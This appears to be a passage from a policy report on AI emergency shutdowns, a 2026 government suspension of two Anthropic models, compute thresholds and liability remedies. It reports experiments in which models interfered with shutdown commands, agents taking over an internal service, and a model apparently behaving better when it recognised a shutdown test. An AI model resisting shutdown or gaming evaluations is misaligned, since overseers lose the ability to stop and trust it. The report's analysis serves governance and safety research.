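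NDTV reports a similar view from Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales. He thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system that its operator controls, but much harder once programs have permission to act on other machines. Papernot gives the example of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one device to another. People would have to stop every copy at the same time. If they stopped 99% of 10,000 copies, the remaining 100 could spread again.

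Governments often don't know where to find the AI systems they might need to shut down. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026), Ngaire Woods of Oxford writes that China and some other countries oversee AI servers and data centres, but most governments do not. She concludes that a simple kill switch no longer exists, if it ever did, and asks governments to prepare for AI-driven attacks by sharing information and setting up rapid-response groups. She is right about AI as a whole, but the US government showed about six weeks later that she was too pessimistic about shutting down a single model on a company's own servers.

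### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had both taken offline within days. The times in the table are US Eastern and come from Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

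| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
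| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted the shutdown by calling officials, and at least five other companies also called them. The shutdown took about a day from Amazon's first call but less than five hours from the directive, so most of the delay was spent deciding whether to act. Although a day is quick for a government, it is a very slow response to an agent that is already attacking something. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

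The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Americans lost access because the government used a trade rule that didn't fit the problem.

The order also restricted who could use the models without requiring Anthropic to shut them down. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the company had to stop running them for its own American staff. An access ban suits a model that helps criminals, which was the government's concern, but it would not have stopped a model that was itself attacking other companies from inside Anthropic's network.

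It is unclear whether the emergency was real. In Anthropic's own tests of the reported technique, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order didn't cover. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem.

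The procedure gave nobody a good way to settle this before the stop. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. Skipping that review saved time but removed a chance to notice that weaker models could do the same thing.

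Nobody has published a measurement of what the suspension cost, but FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives one forecaster's estimates. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because most of the business ran on older models that the order didn't cover. But the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic forecast of its value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of that loss disappeared from the forecast once the controls ended. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecaster's central date for the offering.

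Some of the harm lasted longer. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In its share prospectus, the company warned investors that similar orders could follow and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported one analyst's view that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries.

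*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised after the episode to give the government early access to new models so that officials could look for weaknesses. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. Critics expect a shutdown power to create moral hazard, but a developer that has watched the government switch off a rival's best product has a reason to be careful, or at least to keep officials happy. This effect depends on officials actually using the power. Anthropic's promises also covered only released models and their safeguards, not its internal tests, which it didn't discover were badly isolated until late July.

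### Models that interfere with a shutdown

A stop command can reach a running system and still fail because the system interferes with it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has run the best-known tests of this. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems on a computer the models could control. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem.

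In the first results, from May 2025, researchers asked each model to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered with it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. When the researchers left out that request, o3 interfered in 79 of 100.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction that the shutdown took priority even if the problems remained unfinished, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering.

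Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. It confirmed that the wording of instructions makes a large difference. But some models still interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials when explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. This is awkward for developers, who would normally put such a rule there.

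Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it. The results also don't show that the models wanted to survive, since a model trained to finish tasks may behave the same way because it treats a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing. The motive makes little difference to someone trying to stop the system. If 7% of agents interfered with a stop command, a company running 1,000 of them would have to stop 70 some other way.

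Palisade has since repeated the test with a robot dog controlled by the language model Grok 4. When the model saw someone press the robot's shutdown button, it took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems on a screen.

In all these tests, the model could affect the shutdown mechanism. A company can prevent this by keeping its controls on separate machines and cutting the power if a command fails. The experiments are therefore a good reason not to rely on a model's cooperation, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody could stop it.

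People outside the company may have no way to halt a harmful agent except to put a stop message on a web page that it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this method in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* They made sure that agents saw the message, so the tests measured whether agents complied, not how often they would miss it. Compliance depended strongly on the model, and every message also disrupted agents that were doing legitimate work. The method is therefore unreliable for the owner of a website under attack.

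### When a machine has reason to allow a shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

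Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20% chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value allows the good action and prevents the bad one, for an expected value of 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

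If the robot waits for a perfectly rational human to either allow the action or switch it off, the expected value is that of the larger of U, the action's value to the human, and zero, the value of being switched off. This is never less than the robot would get by acting at once or switching itself off, and it is strictly greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

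A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting to ask the human, and loses something if the human might stop it by mistake. An uncertain robot has less reason to wait as the human becomes less reliable. If the human in the first example makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. Operators who keep stopping useful work because of false alarms would therefore give such a robot a reason to ignore them.

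The result doesn't guarantee that any existing system will allow a shutdown. Developers don't build language models to calculate what a human wants, and a robot with a different goal, such as finishing its maths problems, would have no reason to consult anyone. The game is more useful as a warning that a machine that is sure of its goal resists correction, even if that goal is to help people. Such a machine would look very helpful before anyone tried to stop it.

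### Circuit breakers inside a model

A circuit breaker inside the model would remove the need to halt it from outside. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train one.

As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers kept an unchanged copy of the model and trained a second copy on two sets of examples. For harmful examples, the training penalised the second copy whenever the cosine similarity between its numbers and the original's was above 0. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For harmless examples, the training penalised any difference between the two copies, to keep ordinary behaviour the same. When the second copy started a harmful answer, it would usually end up producing nonsense.

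Circuit breakers were attractive because they acted on the harmful internal state that users' tricks had in common, so developers would not need to foresee every trick. Zou and colleagues reported that the method cut harmful answers by roughly 90% on two small public models, while scores on ordinary tests fell by less than 1%. Later testing found that attackers who adapted to the method could often get past it, so it can serve as one layer of protection but can't be relied on to stop harmful answers by itself.

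Even a perfect circuit breaker would do only part of an emergency stop's job. It interrupts answers that resemble the harmful examples from its training. But an agent can also cause harm through a long series of steps that each look like normal work, such as moving money or changing passwords, and these steps may never trigger the circuit breaker.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Controls built into chips would operate at a lower level than any software an AI system could alter. Ma and Forzani compare two ways of using them. Shutting down a whole chip suits a danger that is certain and severe, but it also stops any unrelated work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. Slowing the chip suits an uncertain danger, because people can adjust the response as they learn more.

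In a simulation of an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, cutting one part of the memory system to an eighth of its normal capacity slowed the chip by 80%, so a one-hour job took five hours. Performance settled at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on a chip that runs a billion cycles a second.

Different chip restrictions slow different stages of a language model's work. The model first processes the user's text, then generates its answer piece by piece. Shrinking the cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip, slowed the first stage by up to 80% but hardly affected the second. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed the second. Whoever set the limit would need to know which stage they wanted to slow, or combine several restrictions.

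Slowing an AI system could give officials more time to decide whether to shut it down. At a fifth of its normal speed, an agent takes 30 minutes to do what it would otherwise do in six minutes. Officials might also be more willing to slow a system than to shut it down. In the earlier example, a $20 billion shutdown to prevent $50 billion of damage was worth ordering only if the chance of escalation was above 40%. If slowing the system cost $2 billion and prevented half the damage, it would be worth doing at any chance above 8%.

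But a slow agent can still send one disastrous command. Slowing works best against harm that builds up over many steps, such as a search for weaknesses in a network. It also has to cover every chip the agent can use. Ma and Forzani leave others to work out how to detect dangerous behaviour. Their mechanism could respond to a detector built into the chip or to a trusted outside authority, whose signals the chip would have to verify. They also assume that nobody can alter the hardware. Both the 80% figure and the claim that other work would hardly suffer come from a simulation and have yet to be tested on real chips.

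### Keeping it stopped

People who depend on a system want it back as soon as it stops. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after its agents had taken over an internal service, and the Hugging Face break-in followed within a week. The shutdown had worked, but OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood how much else was wrong.

The government restored access to Anthropic's models more gradually. It first approved Mythos for more than 100 US companies and agencies, then lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic built the new filter and government researchers tested it. A gradual restart limits the damage if the repair is faulty. But when officials imposed the suspension, they published no conditions for ending it, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell how long it would last.

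A system can also come back without anyone deciding to restart it. Data centres have backup machines that take over when others fail, and an agent's scheduled tasks or passwords may still work when a new copy starts. MuleSoft says the kill order in its product, which blocks an agent's passwords, works even if the agent tries to get round it. Blocking passwords is better than just ending the program, but the claim comes from the vendor, and the order covers only the passwords the product has on record.

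### Which failures would show before an emergency

A timed shutdown drill would show how long staff take to decide, whether the person on call has permission to act, whether every server the company knows about stops, and whether anything restarts by itself an hour later. Customers could also learn which of their essential services stop working. These are ordinary engineering and staffing problems, and a company that hasn't found them before an emergency probably didn't test for them.

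A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to shut the model down from that day, and it does not need a drill to find this out. If someone steals a copy, however, the developer may not know.

Tests with planted attacks can show how much a monitor misses, as Anthropic's did, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Resistance to shutdown is even harder to test, because a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real emergency. Lee and colleagues note that audits of Claude Mythos found signs of this in shutdown scenarios, even though the model didn't say it thought it was being tested. A low rate of interference in a shutdown test is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

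A drill also can't show whether a company's executives or a government would accept the disruption of a real shutdown. Everyone in a drill knows the service will be back in a few minutes, but a real emergency might require switching off a system that millions of people are using, for an unknown length of time, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

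## How compute limits fail

A developer can obey a compute limit and still build the kind of system it was meant to prevent. Training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also use computing power in ways the limit doesn't count. A compute limit can fail gradually over several years, which is harder to notice than a kill switch failing in an emergency.

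### Why regulators count training compute

Regulators want to identify dangerous models before anyone builds them, which is too early to test what the models can do. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute can be estimated in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Doubling both numbers quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^25.

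Companies that rent out computing power can check how much a training run uses without seeing a developer's secrets. The amount also roughly tracks the run's cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect small developers.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010, and models trained with more compute were generally more capable. With more compute, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a fairly predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators also need lower loss to mean more capability, and more capability to mean more risk. None of these three links is exact, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

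### The limits in law and in proposals

All the legal limits in the table are thresholds. Only MIRI's draft treaty contains a cap.

| Source | Training compute | What follows above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers must publish a risk plan and report critical incidents | In force |
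| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers must manage catastrophic risks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | An international body monitors the training run | Proposed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run | Proposed |

The EU's compute threshold is flexible. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on factors such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold itself. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

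Article I of the treaty, as MIRI summarises it, bans developing superintelligence without mentioning compute. The compute limits are a way of enforcing that ban. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 10^24 FLOP cap is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, so inspectors would have to track some very small clusters.

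A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then. A regulator short of staff might want to raise the threshold to concentrate on the newest models, but improvements in training methods are a reason to lower it.

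### The same compute buys more each year

Suppose a law sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third every year. After three years, a developer at the limit could match a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep the same ceiling on capability, the government would have to lower the limit to a 27th of its original value, about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

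Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The estimate used models from before 2024, so the current rate could lie outside that range. The table shows how different rates would affect a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

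| Yearly improvement in methods | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years | Limit that would hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If a government planned for the slowest rate and the fastest turned out to be right, its limit would be about 37 times too high.

Lowering the limit would extend regulation from a few rich companies to academics and start-ups, whose work the government would find much harder to monitor. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $100,000 after three years, which a university department could afford.

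Low caps also become less effective as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within MIRI's cap after one year. The draft treaty therefore lets its technical staff adjust the limits and restricts research into better algorithms. Miotti chose the same cap, 10^24 FLOP, in 2023 because it was around the size of ChatGPT. After three years of threefold annual improvement, that much compute would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, in the same class as GPT-4.

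A cap could speed up or slow down progress in algorithms. Better algorithms would be the only legal way to build a stronger model, so companies would have more reason to look for them. But the benefits of some methods appear only in very large training runs, which the cap would forbid. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and that is another reason to review a cap often instead of writing a schedule of cuts into the law.

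### Work after the main training run

A compute limit that counts only pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, leaves out the compute used in post-training. In post-training, the developer improves the model with smaller sets of examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, the usual kind of post-training, typically took about 1% as much compute, and outside developers often repeated it on the same model. Measuring every version would have taken a lot of work for little gain. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning too when it takes more than 15% of the original compute. They used a scaling law in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Under that law, a detectable improvement of 2% in loss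 requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

Developers have since put much more effort into post-training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training than from a bigger pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, and Epoch expected later models to use more compute again. GPT-5 was probably still above the EU's threshold, but a limit set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and not GPT-5, which is generally more capable.

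The EU and California partly address this problem by counting post-training compute towards their thresholds. The EU's rules also mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training existing models. Many of those models are public, so nobody could stop people from using them, but the treaty could at least prevent large modifications.

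### Compute spent while the model runs

A model can also do better if it uses more computing power to answer each question, known as inference compute, for instance by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

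On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. But the user pays more for every answer, between $1 and $10 if an ordinary answer costs one cent. That is far too much for a free chatbot but very little for a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software. A company that serves millions of people would usually rather train a better model, so training compute is a better guide to the abilities ordinary users will see than to the worst thing one determined user could do.

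The gains from extra inference compute are also limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference compute might not be able to use most of it without much more research. The paper also explains that inference compute is hard to include in a threshold because whether a model exceeded it would depend on how people used the model. A customer could cause a model to exceed the threshold long after the developer had finished building it.

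A cap on chips would work better than a cap on training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a finite chip allowance that would cover every operation, whether the chip was training a model or running one. But this would restrict ordinary customers as well as developers, which supporters of caps generally want to avoid.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which avoids much of the computation that went into training the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that this cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Their examples range from a method that matches ordinary training with 60% less compute to a small model that needed one-fiftieth of its teacher's compute.

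Distillation gives a developer an obvious way around a compute threshold. It could train a teacher model above the limit, never release it, and sell a student model that falls below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or making the threshold ten times lower for students. This workaround may fail in Europe, because the law also allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes.

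Distillation weakens a cap less. If the cap applies to everyone, nobody can train a new teacher model above it. Students could still learn from powerful models that existed before the cap, which would spread those models' abilities to more and cheaper systems. Misuse would become harder to control, but the best model in the world need not get much better, because distillation would mostly copy existing abilities.

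One exception is "kickstarting", in which a teacher model helps a student model early in training and then leaves it to improve on its own. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the student matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and then beat its final score by 42%. The experiment used game-playing agents, so the result may not carry over to language models.

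Multiplying all these savings together could count some of them twice. Distillation is one of the methods that have made training more efficient, so an estimate of overall efficiency may already include some of its benefit.

### Have developers dodged the limits?

Critics have described many possible loopholes in compute limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could split a training run into smaller tasks to stay under a limit on the size of a computing cluster. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points to Biden's executive order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could keep biological data just under half of the total and face the general threshold of 10^26 instead. She also asks how to count the compute for a product made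 of several models. Ten models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each would all fall below the EU's limit of 10^25, although the whole product took 5 × 10^25.

None of these works documents a developer doing any of this to avoid a legal duty. Hooker names two models with biological abilities that the lower threshold would probably have missed, but one of them, Meta's Galactica, came out in 2022, before the order. OpenAI's move towards post-training isn't good evidence of evasion either, because it produced better models for the money, which gave OpenAI a reason to do it even without a threshold.

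If developers were evading a compute threshold, an unusual number of models might fall just below it, much as taxpayers sometimes report incomes just below a higher tax bracket. This would be hard to check because many developers don't publish their training compute. Emails or budgets showing that a company had shrunk a training run to avoid the rules would be much more convincing than such a cluster.

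The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a cap. Exceeding the EU's threshold means extra testing and reporting, which a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a model can afford. Exceeding a cap would be illegal, and a company that stayed below it might be unable to build its next product, so it would have a far stronger reason to look for loopholes.

### When a cap is lifted

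Critics of caps worry about an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power and ideas that builds up while a cap is in force. If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful during the cap, developers could use them all at once when it ends. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, developers might be able to jump straight to runs 64 times larger after a three-year cap. Without the cap, they would have built several intermediate models, and people would have had time to find the problems with each one.

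Supporters of caps reasonably reply that the jump takes developers only to the level of capability they would have reached by then without a cap, and that the world has had less dangerous systems for three years. The overhang makes things worse overall only if the suddenness of the jump does more harm than the delay prevents. That could happen if society learns to handle AI mainly by living with slightly better models each year. It is less likely if researchers can use the delay to learn how to control the models they already have.

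The full 64-fold jump may not be possible either. Companies build enormous data centres because they expect to train and sell larger models, so a cap that investors thought would last should reduce that spending. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, though, and could later switch many of those chips to training. MIRI's draft would restrict chips and research as well as training runs, partly to prevent such a stockpile.

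Governments could also lift a cap gradually. If they raised it fourfold a year, the largest runs would grow no faster than they did from 2010. This works if governments end the cap because they are satisfied larger models are safe. If the cap collapses because one country has secretly broken it, the others will probably try to catch up as quickly as they can. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a cap that is likely to fail than to one that governments can end when they choose.

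### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Nobody could predict which dangerous abilities would appear at either level, so nobody could tell whether the thresholds were right. Two models trained with the same compute also count as equally risky under a threshold, even if only one has had safety training.

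Her main evidence was the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and some of these models beat others more than ten times their size. This is weaker evidence about thresholds than it first appears, because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. A developer can train a small model on a huge amount of text, which increases the training compute without adding parameters. Still, nobody disputes that methods improved a great deal.

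Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and look closely at the top 5% or 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which moves with the typical income. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, also favours moving thresholds. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it builds models that such rules could cover.

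Heim and Koessler, who replied to her directly, agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. But they would use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then use tests of each model's abilities to decide what the developer has to do. They argue that the alternatives are worse for this first step. Capability tests are expensive, come after training has begun, and can be gamed by a company, or by a model that deliberately does badly.

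The disagreement is about how many dangerous models the first filter misses and whether the second filter works. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be tested at all. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, argued that there was little risk of this because the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

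GPT-5 has weakened that argument. Heim and Koessler also expected any change in the link between compute and capability to be gradual, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning longer before answering, and other developers soon followed. The savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report for inference are about as large as the gap between several generations of models. In 2026, Ansari still listed inference, distillation and fine-tuning as unsolved problems for compute thresholds.

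The second filter has turned out to be less reliable than Heim and Koessler's plan requires. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of dangerous capability at which leading companies promise extra protection. OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, so the same model could trigger one company's rules and not the other's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in 2026 without ever setting a level for it. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common standard for biological risk but found too little evidence to support one.

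This doesn't show that Hooker's alternative would work, because her index would need the same kind of tests. Also, if a fifth of next year's models were dangerous, checking only the top 10% would miss half of them even if the index ranked every model perfectly. Heim and Koessler's version is still better for warning a regulator that a large training run is about to begin, but later evidence better supports Hooker's scepticism about whether models below the line are safe.

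### What thresholds and caps can still do

A compute threshold doesn't stop anyone from building a model, so it can't limit capability, however often a government updates it. It can give false assurance if people treat models below it as safe. That risk is greater in California, where the main duties depend on a fixed amount of compute and the developer's revenue. It is smaller in the EU, where the Commission can bring a model under its rules for other reasons, if it has the staff to look for such models and is willing to act. Updating the threshold helps regulators focus on the right developers, but some models below it still need testing.

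A compute cap could limit AI capability, at least for a while, but it would have to count post-training as well as pre-training, apply in every country that could host a large run, and fall as methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. Each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before, giving the affected companies reason to lobby against it. Even if the cap kept pace, existing models would remain in use, and people could still get more out of them with extra inference compute.

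Without those cuts, a cap could give people more false assurance than a threshold would. People know that a threshold allows powerful models under some rules, but they might reasonably believe that a cap has stopped anyone from building them. After three years of threefold annual progress, a developer could legally train a model that would have needed 27 times the cap three years earlier.

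## Ways to keep a safeguard without encouraging risk

A government can write a kill switch law so that developers have less reason to take more risks once they have the switch. Moral hazard, risk compensation, false assurance and regulatory substitution each need a different remedy. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from older industries, such as oil drilling and nuclear power, because compulsory kill switches for frontier AI are still mostly proposals.

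### Making the developer keep part of the loss

Moral hazard weakens if developers have to pay for more of the damage their systems cause. A kill-switch law could say that a late government order doesn't reduce what the developer owes, so that a company can't leave it to the government to stop runaway agents. Courts may also make developers pay more. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

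Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution is worth only $250 million to its owners, and they are better off skipping it.

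Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A 2001 Texas law addressed it by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damage they couldn't afford to pay for. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set each driller's premium according to its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the rule substantially improved small firms' environmental record and reduced their output. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

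This seems to contradict Cohen and Dehejia's finding that more car insurance led to more road deaths. Insurance usually makes people less careful because it covers their losses. But a small driller could already leave the public to pay for much of its losses by going bankrupt, so a premium that rose with its risk gave it a new reason to be careful.

An AI developer's premium would have to rise with risk too. If the developer in the example had to insure against $300 billion of damage, the precaution would cut a fair premium from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, saving the developer more than the precaution costs. But the insurer would need to know that the developer had taken it. A deductible, the part of a loss that policyholders pay themselves, gives the developer a reason to be careful about things the insurer can't see.

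Insurers have long experience of oil spills but almost none of AI disasters, so they would struggle to set a fair premium. They also couldn't pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. Fines avoid this problem if they come before an accident, while the company still has money. Under Lieu's bill, a developer that let its switch stop working could owe up to $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. This gives the developer a good reason to maintain the switch but doesn't stop it from cutting its other safety work.

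### Limiting the risky activity as well

In Trammell's model, a safeguard did more good when a ceiling stopped the laboratory from responding with a more capable system. A law can do something similar by setting separate limits on the risky activity, so that a company with a kill switch doesn't automatically get permission to deploy more agents or give them more access.

A regulator might let a company expand deployment until it has used up half of the risk reduction from a kill switch. If the switch removes 80% of the risk from each deployment, the company could triple its deployments and total risk would still fall to 60% of its old level (3 × 0.2 = 0.6). But if the true reduction is only 40%, tripling deployments would raise total risk by 80% (3 × 0.6 = 1.8). The regulator should therefore rely on test results instead of the company's estimate, and let the company expand in stages.

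California's proposed limit on using AI to design more powerful AI is a rule of this kind. Developers would also have to disclose, according to CalMatters, how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure.

A proposed California initiative would cover more kinds of expansion. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office says the initiative would create a commission that reviews notices of planned increases in AI capability and can delay some of those increases. The same commission could issue emergency orders, so one body would handle emergencies and have some control over the pace of development.

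The best evidence for limiting the activity comes from flood plains. Ding and colleagues found that levees encouraged less extra building after the federal government linked flood insurance to local building limits. Other things also changed in those decades, so the limits may not be the only cause. Unlike a kill switch alone, a limit on building or on AI also forbids some activity that would have been safe.

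### Drills that outsiders run

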